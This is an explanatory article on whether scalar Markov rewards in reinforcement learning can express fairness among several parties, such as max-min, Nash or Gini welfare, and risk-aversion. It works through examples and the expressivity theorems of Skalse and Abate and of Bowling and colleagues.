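# Can a scalar reward express fairness and risk-aversion when an agent acts for several parties?

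## What does it mean to put fairness or caution into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The people who train the agent write a rule that gives it a number, called the reward, after each decision. Training adjusts the agent to make the total reward as large as possible on average. This reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, rather than a vector, which is a list of numbers.

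Many agents act for more than one party. A traffic-light controller, for example, serves the drivers in every lane. Its designers may want fairness, so that no lane waits very long, or caution (risk-aversion), accepting slightly longer waits on average to avoid a rare gridlock. Researchers usually assume that a scalar reward can express any such aim. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) quote it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. Whether that is true of fairness and caution depends a good deal on what "fair" and "express" mean.

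### Rewards, returns and policies

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the reservoir's water level. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as opening a gate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic if the action is sometimes drawn at random. A policy may also depend on the history of the run (one pass through the task from start to end), but most of the theory starts with policies that depend only on the current state.

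A designer might reward the reservoir agent for the power it produces, subtract a penalty at each step when farmers go short of water, and subtract a large penalty for a flood. This is a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the current state and action. A history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far in the run. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, partly because they are standard and partly because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, which makes history-based rewards hard to learn from.

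The return G is the sum of the rewards over one run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards, which works as long as runs end. Since the environment and the policy can both involve chance, one policy π can produce many different runs. Its expected return J(π) is the average return over those runs, weighted by their probability. The goal in standard reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest J(π), so two policies with the same J(π) count as equally good, even if returns vary much more from run to run under one of them.

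With several parties, the designer can keep a separate reward for each. The reward, the return and the expected return are then vectors with one entry per party. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning, and most of them treat the entries as criteria, such as cost and speed. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, treats each entry as the welfare of one user or stakeholder, which raises questions of fairness. If one policy gives parties A and B the expected returns (3, 1) and another gives them (1, 3), neither is better until somebody decides how to trade A's interests against B's. One policy is better without such a decision only if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that its expected return is at least as high for every party and higher for at least one.

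### Welfare functions

A welfare function makes the trade by turning the parties' returns v₁, …, vₙ into one number. Four of them matter most here:

- The sum, v₁ + … + vₙ, or its weighted version w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, with a fixed weight for each party.
- The minimum, which is the return of the worst-off party. Maximising it is the egalitarian or "maximin" rule.
- Nash welfare, the geometric mean (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n), for returns that are not negative.
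- Gini welfare, w₁v₍₁₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, where v₍₁₎ is the lowest return, v₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and the weights are positive and strictly decreasing.

Gini welfare has the form of a weighted sum, with weights attached to ranks rather than to named parties. If A overtakes B, the large weight moves from A to B, which makes the function non-linear.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare the returns (10, 0) and (4, 4). The sum ranks (10, 0) higher, 10 to 8. The minimum and Nash welfare both rank (4, 4) higher, 4 to 0. Gini welfare with weights of 0.7 on the smaller return and 0.3 on the larger also ranks (4, 4) higher, 4 to 3.

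The Pigou-Dalton principle is a standard test of whether a welfare function favours equality. It requires welfare to rise when a richer party transfers some of its return to a poorer one, as long as the amount is less than the gap between them. The sum of returns fails this test, because moving 4 units turns (10, 0) into (6, 4) and leaves the sum at 10. Weng combines this principle with two others. Equal treatment means that swapping the parties' names doesn't change welfare, and efficiency means that a Pareto-dominating vector always scores higher. Gini welfare satisfies all three.

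The minimum does not satisfy these principles. Going from (1, 5, 9) to (1, 6, 8) is a Pigou-Dalton transfer and going from (1, 5, 9) to (1, 50, 90) is a Pareto improvement, but the minimum stays at 1 in both cases. One repair is to compare the worst-off first, break ties by the second worst-off, and so on. Weng points out that this ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), which not everyone will accept. Nash welfare satisfies the principles when all returns are positive, but a single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other parties receive. Its advantage is that multiplying one party's returns by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, as Fan and colleagues note, so nobody has to measure the parties on a common scale.

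The average, Nash welfare and the minimum belong to one family, the power means:

W_p(v) = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average, as p approaches 0 it approaches Nash welfare, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fan and colleagues mistakenly print the 1/n outside the root. For a fixed p this only rescales the scores, so rankings don't change, but the printed formula no longer approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0. For the returns (1, 1) and p = 0.1, the correct value is 1 but the printed formula gives 512, and its value grows without limit as p approaches 0. Gini welfare also ranges between the average and the minimum, depending on its weights. Equal weights would give the average, and Reuel and Ma (2024) note in their survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that the weights (1, 0, …, 0) give the minimum.

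Optimising such a function can reduce average performance only slightly. Weng simulated one intersection with eight lanes and trained two controllers, one to minimise the expected waiting time over all lanes and one to optimise Gini welfare across them. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 420.72 simulator steps with the first controller and 427.05 with the second. The Gini controller therefore made the average wait about 1.5% longer, but it spread the waiting much more evenly. These are preliminary results from a single intersection, so they are weak evidence of how much average performance would fall elsewhere.

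### Caution about a single return

An agent can be risk-averse even when it acts for only one party. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a certain $900,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average, so an agent that maximises expected dollars takes it. Most people would take the certain $900,000, because they value $2,000,000 more than $900,000 but less than twice as much.

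Economists model this with a concave utility function f, whose curve flattens as the amount rises. If f is the square root, the certain sum scores about 949 and the gamble about 707. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(G) is at most f of the average of G for any concave f and any random return G. An agent that maximises the average of f(G) is therefore risk-averse, meaning that it never values a gamble above a certain payment of the same average size, and values the gamble strictly less if the curve bends everywhere.

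A standard choice is exponential utility, 1 − exp(−αc), where c is the amount and α > 0 sets the degree of caution. With c in millions of dollars and α = 1, the certain sum scores 0.59 and the gamble 0.43. Skalse and Abate's definition omits the minus sign in the exponent. Their version is also concave, but it falls as c rises, so receiving nothing would score 0 and receiving $900,000 would score −1.46. The slip does not affect their later result on exponential utility, which covers both signs.

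The same concave function can express both fairness and caution. The logarithm of Nash welfare is the average of the logarithms of the parties' returns. Because the logarithm is concave, an extra unit counts for less the more a party already has, which penalises unequal returns across parties. If the designer applies the same function to each run separately, it also penalises returns that vary from run to run. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this connection and describes the run-by-run criterion as naturally risk-aware.

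### Fair in each run, or fair on average

The welfare function W can be applied before or after averaging over runs. Outcome fairness, or fairness ex post, applies W to the parties' returns G in each run and then averages the results, E[W(G)]. Fairness in expectation, or fairness ex ante, averages each party's returns first and then applies W to the averages, W(E[G]). The literature calls these expected scalarised return (ESR) and scalarised expected return (SER), respectively. The order makes no difference when W is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it can change the result completely when W is the minimum.

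Suppose an agent makes one decision and then the run ends. It can give parties A and B the returns (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). It can also mix policies by picking one at random at the start of a run. The simplest mixture is a fair coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Policy | Expected returns (A, B) | Expected sum | Average of the minimum | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
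| Always favour B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises the equal-weight sum chooses either extreme, or any mixture of the two, but never the compromise. Under outcome fairness with the minimum, the compromise scores highest because it is the only option that leaves nobody with zero, so putting any probability on an extreme lowers the score. Under fairness in expectation, the coin flip scores highest, at 0.5, because the lower of two averages cannot exceed half their total, and the total is never more than 1. Nash welfare gives the same figures as the minimum in both columns.

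No nonnegative weights make the weighted sum prefer the compromise. If A and B have weights a and b, the three options score a, b and 0.4(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least half their total, so one of the extremes scores at least 0.5(a + b) and beats the compromise, unless both weights are zero and all three options tie. In the plane of returns, the point (0.4, 0.4) lies below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and Weng states as a general rule that no choice of weights reaches such a point. If the compromise were worth 0.6 to each party, equal positive weights would select it. Weights of −1 and −1 do select (0.4, 0.4), scoring it −0.8 against −1 for the extremes, but they would score giving both parties nothing even higher.

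Engineers who tune weights by hand can encounter this problem without knowing its cause. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose agent neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the agent neglects other locations instead. Similarly, in the three-option case, raising b above a moves the agent from (1, 0) straight to (0, 1).

Researchers disagree about which order is right. Fan and colleagues choose outcome fairness because they do not want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. Their example is almost identical to this one, except that the compromise gives each party slightly less than 0.5. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They write that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness", because the welfare function is non-linear,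 and that one must optimise the welfare of the expected returns. This seems too strong as a general claim, since outcome fairness leads here to a policy that gives both parties 0.4 every time. A better argument for their view is that each party expects 0.5 from the coin flip and only 0.4 from the compromise, so two parties who care only about their expected returns would both choose the flip.

Hayes and colleagues make the choice depend on how people will use the policy. A commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so averaging first is appropriate. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every journey to go well, and a patient may get only one chance at a treatment, so in these cases the utility should be applied first. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) also recommends averaging first if the policy will run many times and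 the average matters, and applying the utility first if the result of a single run matters. This is sensible for one user with several criteria, but with several parties it assumes that the same A and B return for later runs. If each run serves different people, a good result for B in a later run does not make up for a bad result for the B in an earlier one.

Most multi-objective work averages returns before applying a welfare function. For instance, *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines minimum, Gini and Nash welfare on expected returns. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning fair policies from recorded data, also applies concave functions to expected returns.

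Outcome fairness also allows some unfair outcomes. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to place a facility that several people will use, contrasts the largest expected cost with the expected largest cost, and notes that the second is still an average and does not require every outcome to be fair. Suppose a fourth option gave (1, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. Its minimum averages 0.5, so outcome fairness ranks it above the compromise, although B gets nothing in half the runs.

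### Two meanings of "express"

Suppose the designers have settled on an aim. There are two things they might mean by a reward that expresses it.

In the weaker sense, a reward expresses fairness or caution if it makes the desired policy optimal. This is always possible for a deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate give a reward of 0 when the agent takes the action that the policy would take, and −1 for any other action. The desired policy then earns 0 in total, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches earns less. The policy must be deterministic because no Markov reward makes a random policy, such as the coin flip, the only optimal one. This method has little practical use, since anyone who can write the reward already knows what the agent should do in every state.

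In the stronger sense, a reward expresses an aim if ranking policies by expected return reproduces the aim's policy order, which is its ranking of all policies from worst to best. Skalse and Abate use this sense because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank better imperfect policies above worse ones. Abel and colleagues illustrate the need with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire counts the same as staying harmlessly at the start. They therefore also study tasks that rank policies or runs, and tasks that name a set of acceptable policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses policy orders, to compare rewards with other ways of stating a goal, such as temporal logic.

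This test is strict because a reward fails it by misranking even one pair of policies, including two terrible ones that no training run would produce. But the weaker test accepts rewards that few designers would want. If we add a poorer compromise worth (0.3, 0.3) to the three options, the 0-or-−1 reward still makes (0.4, 0.4) optimal. But it gives −1 to both the poorer compromise and the two extremes, so if training misses the best option, the reward doesn't favor (0.3, 0.3) over leaving one party with nothing.

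Under outcome fairness, a single decision is easy to handle by using the minimum itself as the reward, which gives 0 for each extreme, 0.4 for the compromise and 0.3 for the poorer compromise. The expected reward of every policy, including random ones, then equals the average of the minimum, so the reward ranks all policies correctly. This stops working with more than one decision. Suppose an agent gives A one unit in the first step and B one unit in the second. Both finish with 1, so the minimum of their returns is 1, but the minimum at each step is 0, so the rewards add up to 0.

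## Why can a reward on states express only weighted sums of the parties' returns?

Adding up the minimum at each step is only one attempt at a fair reward, and its failure does not rule out a cleverer one. Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit. Suppose k parties have the rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, and a policy π gives them the expected returns J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π). The designers rank all policies by a rule that uses only these expected returns. By Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1, if any Markov reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the parties' rewards reproduces it too:

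R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. The weights are the same in every state, though some may be zero or negative. If no weighted sum gives the right ranking, no Markov reward does either. The theorem is a reinforcement learning counterpart of one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The environment stays the same. The new reward has to work with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor. Designers who add a record of past returns to the state have built a different environment.
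- The ranking depends only on the parties' expected returns. Fairness in expectation meets this condition, but outcome fairness does not, because it depends on how the parties' returns combine in each run.
- The ranking covers every stationary policy, including the stochastic ones. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and follows the same rule at every step.

The last condition matters, as a single decision between the returns (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3) shows. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.3 rank the four deterministic policies exactly as the minimum expected return does, but no weighted sum can. It would need equal weights to tie (1, 0) with (0, 1), positive weights to rank (0.4, 0.4) above (0.3, 0.3), and negative weights to rank either of those above the first two. The theorem still holds because the designers must also rank a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0,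 1). The flip has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), so the minimum ranks it first, but the four rewards give it an expected reward of 0.

### Flat surfaces and kinked ones

The proof rests on the fact that a policy's expected return depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure m records this, with discounting:

m(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

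The expected return is the sum of m(s, a) × R(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so it is linear in m for any Markov reward, including each party's.

Suppose the agent chooses between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) at every step of an endless run, with γ = 0.9. The entries of m then add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to favour A or B, each of those two actions has an occupancy of 5, and each party has an expected return of 5.

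A list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure only if no entry is negative and the discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in from the step before. These requirements are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each point in it is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, and dividing m(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same formula for runs of fixed length.

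Suppose a Markov reward R reproduces the designers' ranking. If two policies give every party the same expected return, the designers' rule makes them tie, so they must also have the same expected return under R. Since all these returns are linear functions on the polytope, the expected return under R must be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, plus perhaps a constant that does not affect the ranking.

The printed proof contains a small error, but the theorem still holds. The proof relies on a lemma that the set of occupancy measures, which is a polytope, is open, meaning that one can move a little way from any point in every direction the polytope extends without leaving it. This is false for a policy that never takes some available action, because its occupancy measure lies on the polytope's surface. The claim is true for policies that give every action some probability, and the proof needs only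 one such policy.

Fairness is difficult to express for a geometric reason. If we plot policies by the expected returns of A and B, those that tie under a weighted sum lie on a straight line, while those that tie under the minimum lie on an L-shaped line with its corner where the two returns are equal. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a minimum of 1, while (2, 2), halfway between them, has a minimum of 2. Any Markov reward that depends only on these expected returns and scores (3, 1) and (1, 3) equally must give (2, 2) the same score.

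Nash welfare's lines of equal welfare have no corner, but they are curved, so a weighted sum can't match them either. Nash welfare gives 2 to both (4, 1) and (1, 4), and 2.5 to the point halfway between them, where a weighted sum that gave 2 to both would also give 2. Gini welfare is closer to a weighted sum. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the smallest of several weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the parties. For two parties with returns A and B and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is the smaller of 0.7A + 0.3B and 0.3A + 0.7B. A single weighted sum is enough if A is always lower than B, but not if the order can change.

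A scalar reward can express some objectives that are non-linear in the parties' returns. For example, the cube of J₁ + J₂ ranks policies exactly as J₁ + J₂ does, so the sum of the parties' rewards expresses it. The theorem excludes objectives that no order-preserving rescaling can make linear.

### Minimums, priorities and thresholds

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules, each with a few degenerate exceptions. For max-min, the only exception they make is when the same party is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every policy. That party's reward is then enough to express the rule.

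They miss another exception. Suppose B's expected return is always half of A's plus 0.25. A is worse off when A's return is below 0.5, and B is worse off when it is above 0.5, so neither party is always the worse off. But the parties never disagree about which policy is better, because whatever raises A's return also raises B's. It therefore raises the minimum too, so A's reward alone ranks every policy correctly for fairness.

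A lexicographic rule maximises A's expected return and uses B's only to break ties. If the designers rank only deterministic stationary policies, a large enough weight on A's reward reproduces this ranking, because there are finitely many such policies and so the nonzero differences in A's return have a smallest size. Stochastic policies allow arbitrarily small differences, so any fixed weight can fail. For example, with a weight of 1,000 on A and 1 on B, a policy that returns 0.9995 to A and 1 to B scores 1,000.5. It beats a policy that returns 1 to A and 0 to B, which scores 1,000, although the rule ranks the second policy higher. A scalar reward can still express the rule if all policies give one party the same return, or if B's return ranks the policies in the same order as A's or in exactly the reverse order.

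Another rule counts how many parties reach a target, such as an expected return of at least 5. If the designers change a policy gradually, its expected return under a Markov reward also changes gradually, a continuity property that *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* uses to separate Markov rewards from other ways of stating goals. A count jumps between whole numbers. The only exception is that no party's target distinguishes between policies, so that each target is either always met or never met. (Skalse and Abate's definition accidentally ranks policies that meet fewer targets higher, but the result holds either way.)

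The remaining rule maximises B's expected return provided that A's reaches a target, and ranks policies that miss the target by A's return. A Markov reward can express this rule if every policy reaches the target, if none does, or if the two parties' rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate also include the case where A's best attainable return exactly equals the target. Including it is generally a mistake, because several policies may reach the target, and the rule ranks those by B's return while A's reward ranks them equally.

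### Is memory the problem?

Skalse and Abate offer an intuition for these results. They note that some stationary policy always maximises a Markov reward, whereas max-min may require a policy that changes over time. If one action benefits A and another benefits B, the right choice may depend on how much each party has already received.

This intuition is wrong for expected returns. A policy with memory also has an occupancy measure, and the division described above turns that measure into a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. Both policies give every party the same expected return, so any welfare function of those expected returns has the same value under both. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that a stationary stochastic policy is always among the best for Gini welfare, and note that the result holds for any monotonic function.

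The repeated choice between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) shows this directly:

| Policy, with γ = 0.9 | Expected returns (A, B) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Always favour A | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Always compromise | (4, 4) | 4 |
| Alternate, starting with A | (5.26, 4.74) | 4.74 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | (5, 5) | 5 |

No policy can achieve a higher minimum return than the coin toss, because the parties' returns never add up to more than 10. The coin toss needs no memory, yet no weighted sum with positive weights makes it the only optimal policy. If the weights are unequal, the agent always favours the party with the larger weight, and if they are equal, the coin toss ties with giving everything to A.

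Memory does help if the designers allow only deterministic policies. Alternating is then better for both parties than always compromising, but the agent has to remember whose turn it is. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) credits the general result to White (1982), who showed that a deterministic policy that changes over time can Pareto-dominate a stationary one even when no other deterministic stationary policy does. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025), which plans the maintenance of a system with spare components, considers only deterministic policies because people may find random ones unintuitive or hard to trust. Memory also matters under outcome fairness, where the score depends on what A has received in this particular run. But Theorem 1 concerns expected returns and stochastic policies, where the obstacle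 is flatness rather than a lack of memory.

Linearity also explains why maximizing a Markov reward never requires a random policy. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. The best policy for a fair objective may lie in the middle of a face, as the coin toss does.

An objective that no Markov reward expresses can still be easy to optimise. If the designers know the environment and it is small enough, they can treat the occupancy measure as the unknown and maximise a number z, subject to Jᵢ ≥ z for every party i. This is a linear program, for which fast solvers exist. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) solves max-min this way. It also uses a linear program for Gini welfare, but that program has exponentially many constraints and requires a more specialised method.

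The designers can no longer use backward induction, the usual method of solving the last decision first and working back. Suppose a run starts by giving A one unit, and the agent then chooses between (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), without discounting. Over the whole run, (0, 1) is better because the totals are (1, 1) rather than (1.4, 0.4), so the minimum is higher. From the second step onward, (0.4, 0.4) is better because its minimum is 0.4 rather than 0. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer give a similar example for Gini welfare and note that an agent may therefore have reason to switch policies halfway through a run.

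### Grant both requests or deny both

Some fairness aims concern the agent's conduct rather than the parties' returns. Suppose an agent at a public office handles one request from A and one from B, and equal treatment requires it to grant both or deny both. Each request arrives regardless of how the agent handles the other, and the state shows only whose request is open, so the policy does not affect how often the agent visits either request state.

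Let a be the contribution to the expected return from granting A's request, meaning the discounted visits to that state times the reward, and let a′ be the contribution from denying it. Let b and b′ be the same for B. A reward that expresses equal treatment must satisfy both of these lines:

Granting both beats granting only A's: a + b > a + b′, so b > b′.

Denying both beats granting only B's: a′ + b′ > a′ + b, so b′ > b.

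No numbers satisfy both, and changing the discount factor does not help, since it only changes how many visits go into each contribution. This is a fairness version of an example that Abel and colleagues use to prove that some combinations of environment and task have no Markov reward. In their example, the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in two states. The argument works without stochastic policies or any ranking beyond acceptable and unacceptable, so it also rules out rewards that Theorem 1 does not address. If the state at B's request also included how the agent had treated A, a reward could penalise a mismatch.

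A reward can express some similar aims. If the rule is only that the agent must not deny both requests, a reward of 1 for each grant and 0 for each denial ranks all three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one. It does not rank the three equally, and any reward that did would rank the fourth equally too. Abel and colleagues therefore distinguish between making all acceptable policies optimal and only making them better than every unacceptable one.

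They also provide an algorithm that tests whether a suitable reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. It computes the discounted visits for each acceptable policy and each policy that differs from one by a single action, then uses a linear program to look for a reward that separates the two groups. The algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the input. They ran it on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the policies in a set differed more from one another. Real designers don't choose their aims at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often failures occur in practice, but they show that failures are not limited to contrived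 cases.

### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general answer. They start with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. A Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are those that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to characterise expected utility:

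- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designers prefer one or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse that.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
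- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, which may depend on t but not on the histories.

The last axiom is new. It requires u(t·h₁) − u(t·h₂) = γ(t) × (u(h₁) − u(h₂)), where u(h) is the value of a history h, and t·h is h preceded by the step t. Together with the other four axioms, this yields u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), the usual sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues express the axiom through indifference between lotteries, so it does not presuppose a numerical value.

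Fairness aims break different axioms. In this table, the pairs are the returns of A and B:

| Aim | Axiom it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the minimum, Nash welfare or Gini welfare of the expected returns | Independence | (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. Mixing each half-and-half with (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which do not tie. |
| Maximise A's expected return, using B's only to break ties | Continuity | (0, 1) lies between (1, 0) and (0, 0), but no mixture of those two is exactly as good. |
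| Maximise A's expected return provided B's is at least 1 | Independence and continuity | (1, 1) beats (3, 0), which misses the target. Mixing each half-and-half with (0, 2) gives (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), and now the second is better. |
| Maximise the average of the minimum in each run | Temporal γ-indifference | A unit for B adds nothing to the minimum on its own, but adds 1 after a unit for A. |
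| Grant both requests or deny both | Temporal γ-indifference | Granting B's request is better after granting A's and worse after denying it. |
| Leave (3, 1) and (1, 3) unranked | Completeness | The designers neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. |

Having several parties does not by itself break an axiom, since a weighted sum of their returns with a shared discount satisfies all five. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make the same point about animals with several needs. They argue that the problem arises when needs act as limits, such as keeping risk within a survival budget while gathering food, because these can break independence in the same way as the target in the table. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses completeness instead, since accepting the reward hypothesis means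 giving up goals that cannot be compared.

Whether a history-based reward could help depends on which axiom fails. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough for such a reward to exist. At each step, it equals the change in the value of the history so far. Averaging the minimum over runs satisfies those four axioms, and so does the equal-treatment rule if the designers score each run by whether the agent complied. Maximising the minimum of the expected returns does not satisfy all four, because it can treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as tied but prefer a coin flip between them. A history-based reward averages over runs, so the coin flip would have to tie with both.

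Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, interpret these results by analogy with language, treating the reward as syntax and the preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward preserves the meaning because the ranking of policies stays the same. On this view, Theorem 1 describes the limits of one language for goals and leaves open whether the goals that language cannot express are reasonable. However, Abel and Ho's informal summary overstates the 2021 result by saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and colleagues prove only that some environments have such a set. In an environment with a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others can express any set of acceptable policies.

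*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating a goal, some more expressive than a scalar reward. One of these applies an arbitrary function to several expected returns. It can express any objective that assigns a number to each occupancy measure, including every welfare function of the parties' expected returns. But covering all such objectives may take one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Max-min needs only one reward function per party, along with a training method that can optimise the minimum directly.

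## Why can caution about the total not be split into rewards per step?

A similar limit applies to caution, even when the agent acts for only one party. As before, a risk-averse agent maximises the average of f(G) for a concave function f. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Koenig, 2012) applies this criterion to planning. Ordinary training needs a reward at every step, so to train such an agent, a designer must find new step rewards that add up to f(G) in every run.

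Suppose there is no discounting and the agent can repeat a step worth 1. A Markov reward gives that step the same new reward, r, however often the agent has already taken it. The new total therefore rises by r each time:

f(1) − f(0) = r, f(2) − f(1) = r, f(3) − f(2) = r, …

If a function rises by the same amount with each unit, its values at the whole numbers lie on a straight line. It cannot bend between them with smaller steps either, because two steps worth 0.5 reach the same total as one step worth 1. Each must therefore get half the new reward, r/2.

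In a concave function that bends everywhere, the rises shrink. This table shows by how much for the standard risk-averse utility functions, where c is the total:

| Utility function | Rise from c = 1 to c = 2 | Rise from c = 2 to c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 1 − exp(−c) | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Power, √c | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic, ln c | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Quadratic, c − 0.1c² | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With logarithmic utility, a step that takes the total from 1 to 2 needs a reward of 0.69, but the same step needs only 0.41 if it takes the total from 2 to 3. A Markov reward has to be the same in both cases.

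### Adding a discount factor

With discounting, a repeated step contributes less each time, so the argument changes slightly. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent can take a good step worth 1 or a bad step worth 0 in each of the first two rounds, but can take only bad steps after that. Its return is 1.9 if it takes the good step in both rounds, 1 if only in the first, 0.9 if only in the second, and 0 if in neither.

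The runs that return 1.9 and 0 contain, between them, the same steps at the same times as the runs that return 1 and 0.9. Whatever the new step rewards are, the two pairs of runs must have the same combined new return:

f(1.9) + f(0) = f(1) + f(0.9)

The square root breaks this equation, with 1.38 on the left and 1.95 on the right. Any strictly concave function also makes the left side smaller than the right, at any discount factor. Adding the round number to the state does not help, because rewards that depend on the round would still have to satisfy the equation.

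Skalse and Abate prove a more general result, their Theorem 2. Let R₁ and R₂ be two Markov rewards for the same states and actions, with returns G₁ and G₂ and a discount factor of at least 0.5. If G₁ and G₂ rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then there are constants a and b, with b > 0, such that for every run

G₁ = b × G₂ + a

The only possible changes are affine ones, which rescale the return and add a constant. Neither affects which of two gambles has the higher expected return. Therefore, if a reward ranks runs by their total when nothing is left to chance, an agent that maximises it must be neutral about gambles over that total. This is a stronger result than ruling out an exact match with some chosen f.

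An example with γ = 0.5 and three kinds of step, worth 0, 0.75 and 1, shows why. Taking the middle step forever returns 1.5. Taking the best step twice and the worst step from then on also returns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The two runs tie under the old reward, so they must tie under the new one. If the new reward is still 0 for the worst step and 1 for the best, the second run still returns 1.5, so the middle step must again be worth 0.75.

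The same reasoning determines the reward of every intermediate step, provided that some sequence of best and worst steps has exactly the right return. We can build this sequence by going through the rounds in order and choosing the best step whenever its discounted value is no more than the return still needed. This reaches every target if γ is at least 0.5, because the later rounds together are then worth at least as much as the current one. Skalse and Abate's proof does the equivalent by writing the target in base 1/γ, using only the digits 0 and 1.

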